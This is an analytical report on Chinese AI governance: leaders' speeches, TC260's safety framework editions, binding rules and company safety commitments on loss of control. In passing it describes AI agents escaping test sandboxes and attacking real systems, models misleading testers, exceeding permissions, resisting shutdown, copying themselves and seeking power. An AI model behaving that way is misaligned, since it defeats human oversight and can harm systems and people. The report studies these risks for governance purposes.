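Near the end of the English version of the speech, Xi says that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese version, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly those measures must improve. He does not say in that sentence that AI development should wait for them. Elsewhere in the speech, he compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". By contrast, the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted governments to be able to halt training until independent experts had approved a safety case.

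Xi also encouraged open-source AI in the speech, which makes control harder. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so there would be far fewer ways to respond in an emergency. Xi did not discuss this conflict between openness and control. Kendra Schaefer takes his encouragement as a sign that China isn't ready to give up open-source AI, despite the safety concerns.

Immediately after calling for AI to stay under human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Fortune (2026) linked this remark to the American-led restrictions that have cut China off from some advanced technology.

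Xi also made promises that can be checked in five years. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese early-warning system for weather.

### What each statement requires

The wording of these statements is often similar, but they ask different people to do different things.

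| Statement | Kind of commitment | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun at the Security Council, July 2023 | Principle, with requests to others | Governments, to test AI; leading companies, to avoid dangerous technologies |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Principle, with requests to others | Developers, to keep AI under human control; governments, to set up risk-based testing |
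| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Principle | All the signatories, to cooperate on risks |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Promise of action | Chinese authorities, to supervise AI safety and manage generative AI |
| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | Principle for the two states' own conduct | China and the United States, to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people |
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | Request, with an offer to negotiate | All countries, to agree on rules through the UN |
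| Li Qiang in Shanghai, July 2025 | Request | All countries, to form a global framework |
| Xi at the Politburo, January 2026 | Instruction to act | Chinese officials, to build monitoring, warning and response systems |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Principle and request on control; promise of action on aid | All countries, to build safeguards; China, to provide training, centres and weather warnings |

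Only the Third Plenum decision and the Politburo speech direct Chinese authorities to build something that could help keep AI under control. Neither was a promise to foreign governments, so those governments have little basis for complaint if progress is slow.

### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei also wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese developers to preserve the American lead, because he thought a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

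The Chinese reaction was hostile at first. CNA reports that on 13 September the state-run Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The next day a China Daily editorial called the three men's remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI.

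On 15 September Guo was more conciliatory. He said the speed of AI's progress made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His remark closely follows the end of Xi's July speech, and he repeated the phrase about inherent and secondary risks. He added that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the UN should play the main role.

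Beijing therefore rejected the proposal without denying the danger. Even the Global Times argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control. China Daily wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". On the day China Daily's editorial appeared, TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes a warning about AI that improves itself.

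China had good reason to object to Amodei's terms. He was asking American companies to slow down while Washington held their Chinese competitors back, which would keep China behind the United States. But that objection applies to his version of a slowdown and leaves open whether companies are developing AI too fast. China Daily proposed dialogue and Guo proposed a global framework, but neither proposal would require developers to slow down during negotiations.

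Chinese regulators have shown that they can delay AI products. In 2023, companies put off launching chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products once the rules took effect in August. But the delay applied only to public launches, and a company can keep training a more capable model while it waits for permission to release the last one.

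### The dialogue with the United States

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI under Biden, in talks the White House described in 2024 as "candid and constructive". Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026. The next exchange was due by November.

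China and the United States used different names for the dialogue. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The name could affect the agenda, since a dialogue about superintelligence would naturally start with systems that people might be unable to control, while one about AI in general could focus on chip exports or cybercrime.

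The incident channel is more practical than anything Xi proposed in July. If an AI system escapes from a test and attacks computers abroad, the attack can look like a hostile government operation, and a quick message could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The channel would not stop the escape, though. Its usefulness depends on what the two sides count as an incident and how soon they have to report one, since a company may not know for days that its own system is responsible.

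### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster on the international body it proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Xi called it a response to the wishes of the Global South, meaning developing countries.

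WAICO shows that Chinese leaders can turn an AI proposal into an institution within a year when they want to, but control of advanced AI appears to be a small part of its work. Its members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", and the Chinese foreign ministry has emphasised sharing AI's benefits and narrowing the gap between countries. China Daily does not mention WAICO having any power to inspect developers or restrict what they build.

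Schaefer sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been particularly successful. She thinks this offer is better than most because many countries cannot afford the leading American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. She is waiting for a broader range of countries to join before concluding that it is working.

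### Concern about control, or a bid for leadership?

MIRI argues in a memo that China's leaders are serious and have consistently signalled since at least 2017 that they are willing to work with other countries on governing AI. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has an interest in finding a willing partner, and it chooses quotations that favour its case. For example, it quotes Xi's call for human control but omits his attack on American security policy in the same paragraph.

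Xi's January speech is better evidence because he gave it to the Politburo behind closed doors, and the official summary left out the reference to loss of control. A leader who only wanted to impress foreigners would probably not have started with a private speech. The July speech repeated the January formula of monitoring, warning and emergency response, so that part of his message was not written just for an international audience.

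Regulators have also become more specific. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sealed test environments, evade their safety limits and attack real systems. This fairly precisely describes what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The detail suggests that officials are worried about more than China's image, since much vaguer language would have been enough to protect that.

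Those who see a bid for leadership can point to the timing. Lu writes that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, as a distant problem while their own models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she argues, China needs to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead, especially in markets where it hopes people will adopt its AI. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic. The same timing would fit real concern, because a country without frontier models faces much less risk of losing control of its AI.

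China's concrete offers are stronger evidence for this reading. The training places, the application centres and WAICO all build influence in developing countries, and they would be worth having even if AI posed no risk of escaping control. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks these countries are the intended audience for much of what Beijing says about AI. She also doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its politics, citing Taiwan, which is building its own language model partly to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

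A third motive is ordinary national security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government with this worry would want better monitoring and emergency response even if it expected every AI system to obey its owner. Arcesati finds the same ambiguity in reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open-source models. The restrictions might come from fear of what the models could do or from a wish to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

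Several of these motives are probably at work together. Xi can believe that AI might escape human control and also see that saying so in Shanghai wins China friends. Concern is clearest in the party's internal instructions and regulators' statements, while the money and new institutions have gone mainly towards international influence. Evidence of concern would be stronger if China gave up an advantage, for example by holding back a commercially valuable Chinese model because it had evaded its developers' control in a test.

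## What do Chinese standards and laws require of developers?

Chinese regulators can keep an AI product off the public market, but the main binding rules direct them to look for unlawful content, mishandled data and weak cybersecurity. None of those rules sets a test of whether a model would evade its developers' control, so a company could comply with all of them without anyone checking for this. The AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control far more extensively, but it is a voluntary guide. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has updated it every September since 2024.

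### Three editions of the framework

The first edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (v1.0, 2024) lists loss of control last. It separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and places "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" at the end of the second group, under ethics. Earlier entries include biased training data, office workers pasting secrets into chatbots, and foreign export restrictions. The one-sentence entry on loss of control describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from people.

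That sentence lists self-awareness, for which there is no agreed test, alongside behaviour that developers can check for, such as a model copying itself to another computer. A system wouldn't need to be self-aware to do any of the other things on the list, so including self-awareness makes the risk sound more remote than it may be.

The second edition, published in September 2025, added the possibility that an AI system's intelligence could increase suddenly. According to CNA, it describes an unexpectedly large "leap", after which the system acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power. TC260 also made preventing loss of control a governance principle and added an appendix on trustworthy AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that human control comes first in the appendix. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory,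 called the change a "major leap" in governance logic in a commentary for the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition, treats as current some dangers that earlier editions placed in the future. It lists unexpected behaviour as an inherent risk of models, alongside familiar faults such as made-up answers. This behaviour includes overstepping permissions to finish a task, misleading testers and disregarding instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of such behaviour and warns that it creates new problems for controlling and interrupting models and for the validity of safety tests. The warning about tests resembles Andrew Yao's argument about deception, and it weakens the framework's own recommendations, many of which rely on testing.

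The text also helps to explain Xi Jinping's July 2026 reference to inherent and secondary risks, which he did not define. TC260 classes a model misleading its testers as an inherent risk, and AI escaping human control altogether as a secondary risk, along with effects on social structure, the environment and ethics. This division lets engineers work on one fault at a time, but it separates the behaviour that might lead to a loss of control from the loss itself. A developer could therefore fix individual faults without checking whether people could still stop the whole system.

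Under cybersecurity, TC260 describes a third form of the risk, in which agents pursuing a legitimate task form the intention to attack and break into other systems without anyone telling them to. It says that serious cases could cause large-scale incidents without warning. Because this scenario involves neither a hostile AI nor a criminal, it is much easier to test for than the power-seeking AI described in the first edition.

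| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the risk | Future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Current models that evade limits or mislead testers; AI that improves itself faster than people can follow |
| Place in the document | Last entry, under ethical risks | A governance principle, and first in the appendix on trustworthy AI | Preface, governance principle, and all three groups of risks |
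| Safeguards most relevant to control | Alignment and sandbox testing by developers; human supervision by important users | Ultimate human control as a principle of trustworthy AI; grading of risks | Monitoring, warning and emergency response; limited permissions and human approval for agents |

Version 3.0 pays more attention to loss of control, but it is one of many dangers in the document. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, lists others, including threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. It argues that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about technology escaping the order of state and society. That contrast is too sharp, since version 3.0 contains both worries. The article also highlights that version 3.0 treats foreign export controls as an inherent risk of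 AI, but TC260 had already classified them that way in 2024.

Other official research ranks loss of control fairly low. A long safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk from AGI but rated it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. That reasoning is sound for deciding how to allocate inspectors this year, but weaker for setting priorities in research and standards, which can take longer to prepare than the danger takes to arrive.

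### The passage on self-improving AI

TC260 discusses recursive self-improvement in the preface to version 3.0. It writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models and algorithms learn, optimise and improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what humans can anticipate and control.

The passage calls only for attention and vigilance. It doesn't specify a measure of self-improvement, such as the share of a laboratory's research that its own models carry out, or a level at which a developer should slow down. The framework's list of inherent model risks also omits self-improvement. By contrast, the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to forbid any AI system from improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

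The framework's principles help explain the restraint. TC260 calls promoting innovation the top priority, as it did in 2024, and asks regulators to be tolerant of AI research. It also calls for timely action against risks to human survival and proposes to "actively study" common guidelines for catastrophic risks. Those guidelines might include a limit on self-improvement, but the proposal is only to study them.

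### Safeguards from design to retirement

Version 1.0 gave developers several useful tasks. They should find effective and reliable alignment methods, test models in sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what a system can reach), report the safety problems they find, and make sure commercial products can return to an earlier version. TC260 did not connect any of these tasks to its scenario of uncontrollable AI. It classed that scenario as an ethical risk, but its technical measures for ethical risks covered only discrimination and emergency controls in important sectors.

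The clearest instructions on human control were for users. Government departments and operators of critical infrastructure were to supervise AI, keep it under human authorisation, and be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident. These precautions are sensible, but a power company, for example, can't see how a developer trained the model or the results of the developer's tests, so it would probably notice a problem only after the model had begun to misbehave.

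TC260 also proposed in 2024 to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed an unspecified threshold, and to require protection throughout their life cycle, starting at the design stage. This was the closest the first edition came to treating very capable models as a special category regardless of their use.

CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that, under version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design and development to launch, operation and retirement. The framework grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads, on a scale that has five levels, according to OhmyNews. A capable model in a research laboratory might therefore rate as high risk for its intelligence but low risk for where it is used and how widely it spreads.

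An appendix recommends giving each AI agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and shut down any processes it left running.

Such limits would help prevent ordinary accidents. An agent that can't send payments can't empty an account by mistake, and a person who has to approve each deletion may catch an error. But the limits depend on the agent staying within its permissions, and the same document warns that models may obtain permissions nobody gave them. A developer would have to test the limits against a model trying to get around them, which is harder than checking that they exist.

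Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, told CNR that it combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which also took part in the drafting, said compliance testing needed improvement, with an urgent lack of regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He did not mention tests for deception or autonomous behaviour, which are presumably even less developed.

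### How a recommendation becomes a rule

The framework has no legal force of its own, and TC260 cannot fine a developer or withdraw a product. China Daily reported that the 2025 appendix "mandates" ultimate human control, but foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described version 3.0 more accurately as setting out recommendations, ETV Bharat reported.

The AI Safety Governance Framework still carries official weight. The CAC guided the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator is keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates rather than hurrying into new binding laws. The framework therefore gives companies an early indication of what the regulator may later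 require.

Recommendations usually gain force through national standards. Standards marked GB are mandatory, those marked GB/T are recommended, and GB/Z documents provide guidance. A GB/T standard can still become hard to avoid if regulators use it to judge applications. OhmyNews describes a path from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to how companies grade their own systems.

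Standards can also start with industry associations. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that industry bodies could bring users and security firms together to write association standards, which might later become industry or national standards. A promise that companies make through an association could become part of those standards in this way.

Recommendations can become legal requirements, as labels on AI-generated content show. TC260's 2024 framework called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels. Since September 2025, measures from the CAC and three other agencies have required them, and a mandatory national standard explains how to apply them. The framework was not the only cause, because China had required labels on some synthetic media since 2023 and regulators were already working on the new rules. A requirement to prove that a model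 will not deceive its developers would also be expensive and hard to check, unlike a labeling requirement.

The next binding standard will most likely cover AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk. They asked developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final decision. CNA reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, believes it would be the world's first.

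That standard could require a test of human control, such as whether an operator can interrupt an agent mid-task, or it could cover only passwords and data leaks. A report on agent security, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, suggests that the drafters may include some of both. The report concentrates on leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also includes constraints on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years.

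A general AI law is further away. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi had called for better laws a month earlier, and version 3.0 repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word. None of these statements includes a date or draft text that developers could prepare for.

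### The binding rules

Developers of advanced models already have to comply with several laws and regulations, most of which regulators wrote with other problems in mind.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Penalties | Test for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services, August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services able to influence public opinion | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; fines under other laws | None |
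| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Network operators, including most online companies | Protection of networks and data; emergency plans | Fines of up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases | None |
| Trial measures on science and technology ethics review, December 2023 | Universities, institutes and companies doing sensitive research | Committee review of projects; a second expert review for some | Orders to correct, loss of state research funding, other legal penalties | None set, though a committee could ask |
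| Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, November 2025 | Network operators | Fast reports of serious incidents | Legal penalties, heavier for late or concealed reports with serious results | None |

The generative AI measures have the most direct effect on a model's release. Companies prepare for the assessment using requirements that TC260 published in February 2024, which later became a recommended national standard. The requirements list 31 risks and call for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all of them. The risks include incitement to subvert the state, ethnic discrimination, privacy violations and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

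Loss of control is not one of the 31 risks. The questions test what a model will write, such as whether it refuses to praise separatism or explain how to commit a crime. They reveal little about what the model would do with access to a company's servers. Some developers add their own tests for that, but the filing doesn't depend on them.

The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, under which the state supports research, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concluded that the revision created no new binding duties for AI developers. The amendment also raised fines, which could affect a developer whose agent damaged critical infrastructure if the company had neglected network security. The fines would punish that neglect whether or not AI was involved.

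Of China's requirements for developers, ethics review comes closest to addressing whether people can keep control of advanced AI. Outside experts must re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger safety or health. A careful ethics committee might ask how people would stop such a system, but the review measures include no test for this and no level of risk at which the committee must refuse approval. The committee usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the research. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft ethics rules specifically for AI, with controllability among the principles. "Controllability" has several meanings in Chinese policy, so a committee could decide that a system is controllable because it is reliable and secure, without considering whether it might deceive people.

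China's incident-reporting rules apply only after networks, information systems or data have been harmed. Most network operators have four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial internet regulator, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules would cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but normally not a model that tried to mislead its testers and failed. Reports of such failed attempts might be the most useful, since they could reach other developers before a similar model succeeded. TC260 has also published emergency-response guidelines for AI services, but these are voluntary.

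Some binding AI rules protect consumers. The measures on services that imitate human interaction, for instance, restrict virtual partners for minors. They address a real harm, people becoming too attached to a machine, but have little to do with whether developers can switch the machine off.

### Training and internal use before release

The most important gap is that Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and let thousands of its own engineers use it without a security assessment under those measures. The rules on lawful training data apply once the company provides a public service, but they do not address how capable the model may become.

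Other laws still require the laboratory to secure its networks and handle personal data lawfully, and its research may need ethics review. None of these rules requires it to notify a regulator before starting a very large training run, or to test the resulting model for the ability to copy itself before connecting it to internal systems. The safety guidelines for research and development in version 3.0 cover this stage but are voluntary.

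The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during an evaluation, before any public launch that a regulator could have delayed. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident, the cybersecurity rules would probably require a report once the agents had caused serious harm. But no filing rule would have required the laboratory to show beforehand that its test environment could contain them.

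Regulating AI at release has advantages because release is visible, companies can't avoid it if they want customers, and most everyday harms begin there. Overseeing training would need inspectors who understand unfinished models, and it might expose trade secrets or slow harmless research. A rule covering only the most capable systems could avoid many of these problems, and TC260's 2024 proposal for registration above a threshold could have been a start.

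### Possible limits on open-weight models

The moment of release matters even more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. TC260 writes in version 3.0 that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders find them hard to audit.

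The 2024 edition of TC260's framework called on developers to share AI technology under open-source terms and to follow export controls when supplying models abroad. Sheehan and Singer find that the 2025 edition shows growing concern about misuse of open models but contains little to counter it. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards now include a role for outside evaluators and security researchers in testing and auditing open models. An audit could lead a developer to hold back a dangerous model only if it took place before release, since a later one could mainly warn people who had already downloaded the model.

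According to reports in July 2026, China might restrict foreign access to its open models. Later that month, Schaefer (2026) mentioned tighter regulation and a "willingness to slow model releases" among Beijing's recent policies, and linked them to a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries will use. If she is right, Beijing can accept a short delay but has a strong reason to keep releasing open models, because they are much of what attracts those countries to Chinese technology.

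By late October, China had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight", which suggests that the broadest fears of July have not come true. Export controls are not well suited to keeping AI under human control, because they govern who outside China may obtain a technology, and a model that deceives its developers is just as dangerous inside China.

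## What did Chinese companies promise?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to put someone in charge of AI safety, test their models before release, protect their data and computer systems, tell the public about risks, and do safety research. The promises don't require a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. Three of the 17 (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) also signed the international Seoul commitments, in which they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below limits they set beforehand.

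The domestic promises still matter because the signatories also agreed to manage risk during development, which China's rules on generative AI do not cover.

### The six AI Safety Commitments

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) from the China AI Industry Alliance (another English name for the AIIA) are fewer than 600 words long in English. They contain no deadlines or numerical targets, so each company decides most of the details itself.

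Under Commitment I, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team, and manages risk from development through to deployment. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" safety measures when it open-sources a model. A baseline is a minimum standard of safety and the closest thing in the six commitments to a risk threshold, but a company doesn't have to take any particular action when a model falls short of it. Under the Chinese wording of the 2025 revision, the baseline should fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), so a company could consider its commercial needs when setting one.

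A company would break this promise if it had no safety leader or no baseline. It is much harder to say when a safety team is too weak, and a company could keep the promise with a team that has no power to stop a launch. According to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the research, IT and legal departments whose help it needs.

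Under Commitment II, a company's experts should "rigorously test" a model before the company releases or updates it, using simulation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails). For large models, they should prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Releasing a model without any red-teaming would be the clearest breach of the six commitments. However, the company chooses the tests and the pass mark, and can do all the testing itself.

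These priorities would suit a customer choosing a product. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a model reasons reliably about medicine. A company could test this thoroughly without checking whether the model would deceive its operators, copy itself or help someone make a weapon. The Seoul signatories promised red-teaming to identify severe threats. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the Chinese signatories as promising the same, but their testing commitment doesn't mention severe threats.

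CAICT has since encouraged developers, in the January 2026 report, to explore more demanding "autonomy tests" (自主性测试) for models that comply on the surface while breaking the rules in substance. One method is to disguise a test as a routine task to try to reveal abilities that a model would otherwise hide. The signatories have not promised to run such tests.

Commitments III and IV cover information security. Companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in a model's training data, and to encrypt operational data and control access to it. They also promise to monitor the software and hardware their AI systems run on, to look for weaknesses by simulating break-ins, and to prepare for emergencies. A company that ignored a known poisoning attack or had no emergency plan would break these commitments. But each company decides how strong its encryption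 must be and how often "regular" testing happens.

CAICT gives an example of how such security can fail. People ran DeepSeek's models on their own computers using a program called Ollama, which by default left a network port open and did not check who was connecting. An outsider could extract sensitive material, feed the system false information or make it unavailable. Commitment IV would have done little to prevent this, because DeepSeek had published the models but other people were running them.

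Good security also helps contain a misbehaving agent, since an agent without the right passwords can reach fewer machines. But neither security commitment mentions the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy to run the model elsewhere. The Seoul signatories do promise to protect unreleased weights, including from theft by employees.

Under Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and explain clearly what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are. They can warn the public about risks in the model's documentation or in a service agreement. A company would break this commitment by publishing nothing, and arguably also by concealing a serious risk it knew about. But companies don't have to publish test results or report incidents. In CAICT's tests, language models made things up in more than 10% of their outputs. A developer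 could keep its transparency promise by warning that answers may be inaccurate, without disclosing how often its model is wrong.

Only Commitment VI touches on loss of control. Companies promise to assess the risks of new applications, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied intelligence, and to share their findings with the public. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is not defined and could cover both an agent that ignores an instruction to stop and a robot arm that moves erratically because of a faulty sensor.

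A company would have to do some research of this kind to keep this promise, but a single short study might be enough. The promise also doesn't restrict what a company does with the results. If researchers found that an agent sometimes ignored instructions to stop, the company could publish a paper about the problem and release the agent the next day. Concordia AI singles out this commitment as the part of the pledge that aligns with international priorities. The commitment covers the same subject as those priorities, but the Seoul signatories also promised to act on what they find.

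### The signatories and the missing developers

The first 17 signatories include most of China's best-known AI developers:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Ant Group, together with Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of ByteDance;
- the model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm;
- the security company 360;
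- the state-owned operator China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

Some of these companies are hard to recognise in the English list, which translates or transliterates their legal names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Someone searching the list for "DeepSeek" could wrongly conclude that the company had not signed.

The legal names also leave unclear how much of each company the pledge covers. China Mobile signed as a group, but ByteDance and China Telecom each signed through a subsidiary. ByteDance could argue that the pledge covers only its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and not researchers elsewhere in the company. That argument would be hard to defend in public because Volcano Engine sells access to ByteDance's models, but the commitments don't rule it out.

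By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories. It did not name the five that joined after the first list, so some of the developers missing from that list may be among them.

The most important company missing from that list is Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) calls its Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the world's largest open-source model. The promise to take safety measures for open-source releases would be especially relevant to Moonshot, though size alone doesn't make a model dangerous. Singer described Moonshot as a strong developer in January 2025, so it was already well known enough for the alliance to invite.

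Two other leading start-ups, Baichuan and ModelBest, are also missing from the first list. In June 2024, according to Concordia AI, Baichuan's chief executive compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Some of the executives who had spoken most openly about extreme risks thus ran companies outside the original pledge. These companies may have declined to sign, or the alliance may not have asked them.

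### The 2025 Commitments Framework

On 26 July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA released a revised version of the pledge. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven points instead of six, but most of the wording is the same in the two English versions.

| Part of the pledge | Change between 2024 and 2025 |
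|---|---|
| Preamble | The members of CnAISDA, led by CAICT, now launch the commitments |
| I. Organisation and risk management | No change of substance; the English more often pairs "safety" with "security" |
| II. Testing | No change of substance |
| III. Data | A user-uploaded "database" becomes a "knowledge base" |
| IV. Infrastructure | Simulated "risks" become simulated "risk scenarios" |
| V. Transparency | No change of substance |
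| VI. Frontier research | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence disappear; misuse in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios takes their place |
| VII. International cooperation | New: exchange of experience with other countries, public education and skills training |

In their 2024 research commitment, companies promised mainly to assess risks. The 2025 version also calls on them to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, but doesn't specify which settings. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, who led the release of the framework, was probably thinking of the weapons misuse he warned about that month.

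The revision is weaker on control, however. The Chinese text of the sixth point uses the word 滥用 (misuse) twice but mentions neither agents (智能体) nor anything uncontrollable. The word 失控 (loss of control) appears nowhere in the seven points. The sixth point's heading promises to prevent safety risks in "frontier fields", which could cover an AI system that escapes control, but the text under it is about people misusing AI, so a company could reasonably read the heading as being about misuse too.

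The drafters almost certainly knew about loss of control when they left it out, since Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed the scientists' Shanghai statement the same month. Six months later, CAICT's report described experiments in which American models had resisted shutdown and tried to evade testing. CAICT has not explained the change. The drafters might have thought misuse was more urgent or easier to agree on with companies, or they might have condensed the sixth point to make room for the new one.

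In AI Frontiers, Singer and his colleagues interpret the revision more favourably, as putting slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. They also report that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. The evidence doesn't support this if it means that DeepSeek declined to sign a text its competitors signed. According to CAICT's announcement, published with the CnAISDA text, representatives of CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID released the framework. The announcement lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence from it doesn't show that DeepSeek acted differently from Alibaba or Tencent, which aren't listed either.

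According to the announcement, CAICT planned to carry out the framework with "signing companies" (签署企业) through disclosure and testing. It probably meant the companies that had signed in 2024. In January 2026, its count of 22 signatories was still for the original commitments, and it said that companies had disclosed their practices under the six original headings. Companies therefore seem to have signed only the original text. If so, the 2025 revision did not release them from their promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents.

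The framework's preamble also differs slightly between English and Chinese. In English, its supporters "will ensure" that uses of AI remain people-centred, while in Chinese they will promote this (促进). The English version describes self-discipline as a way to gain the trust of "the international community", and the Chinese version as a way to gain the trust of society (社会信任). Neither difference changes what a company has to do, but both make the English version sound like a stronger promise to foreigners.

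### The Seoul commitments

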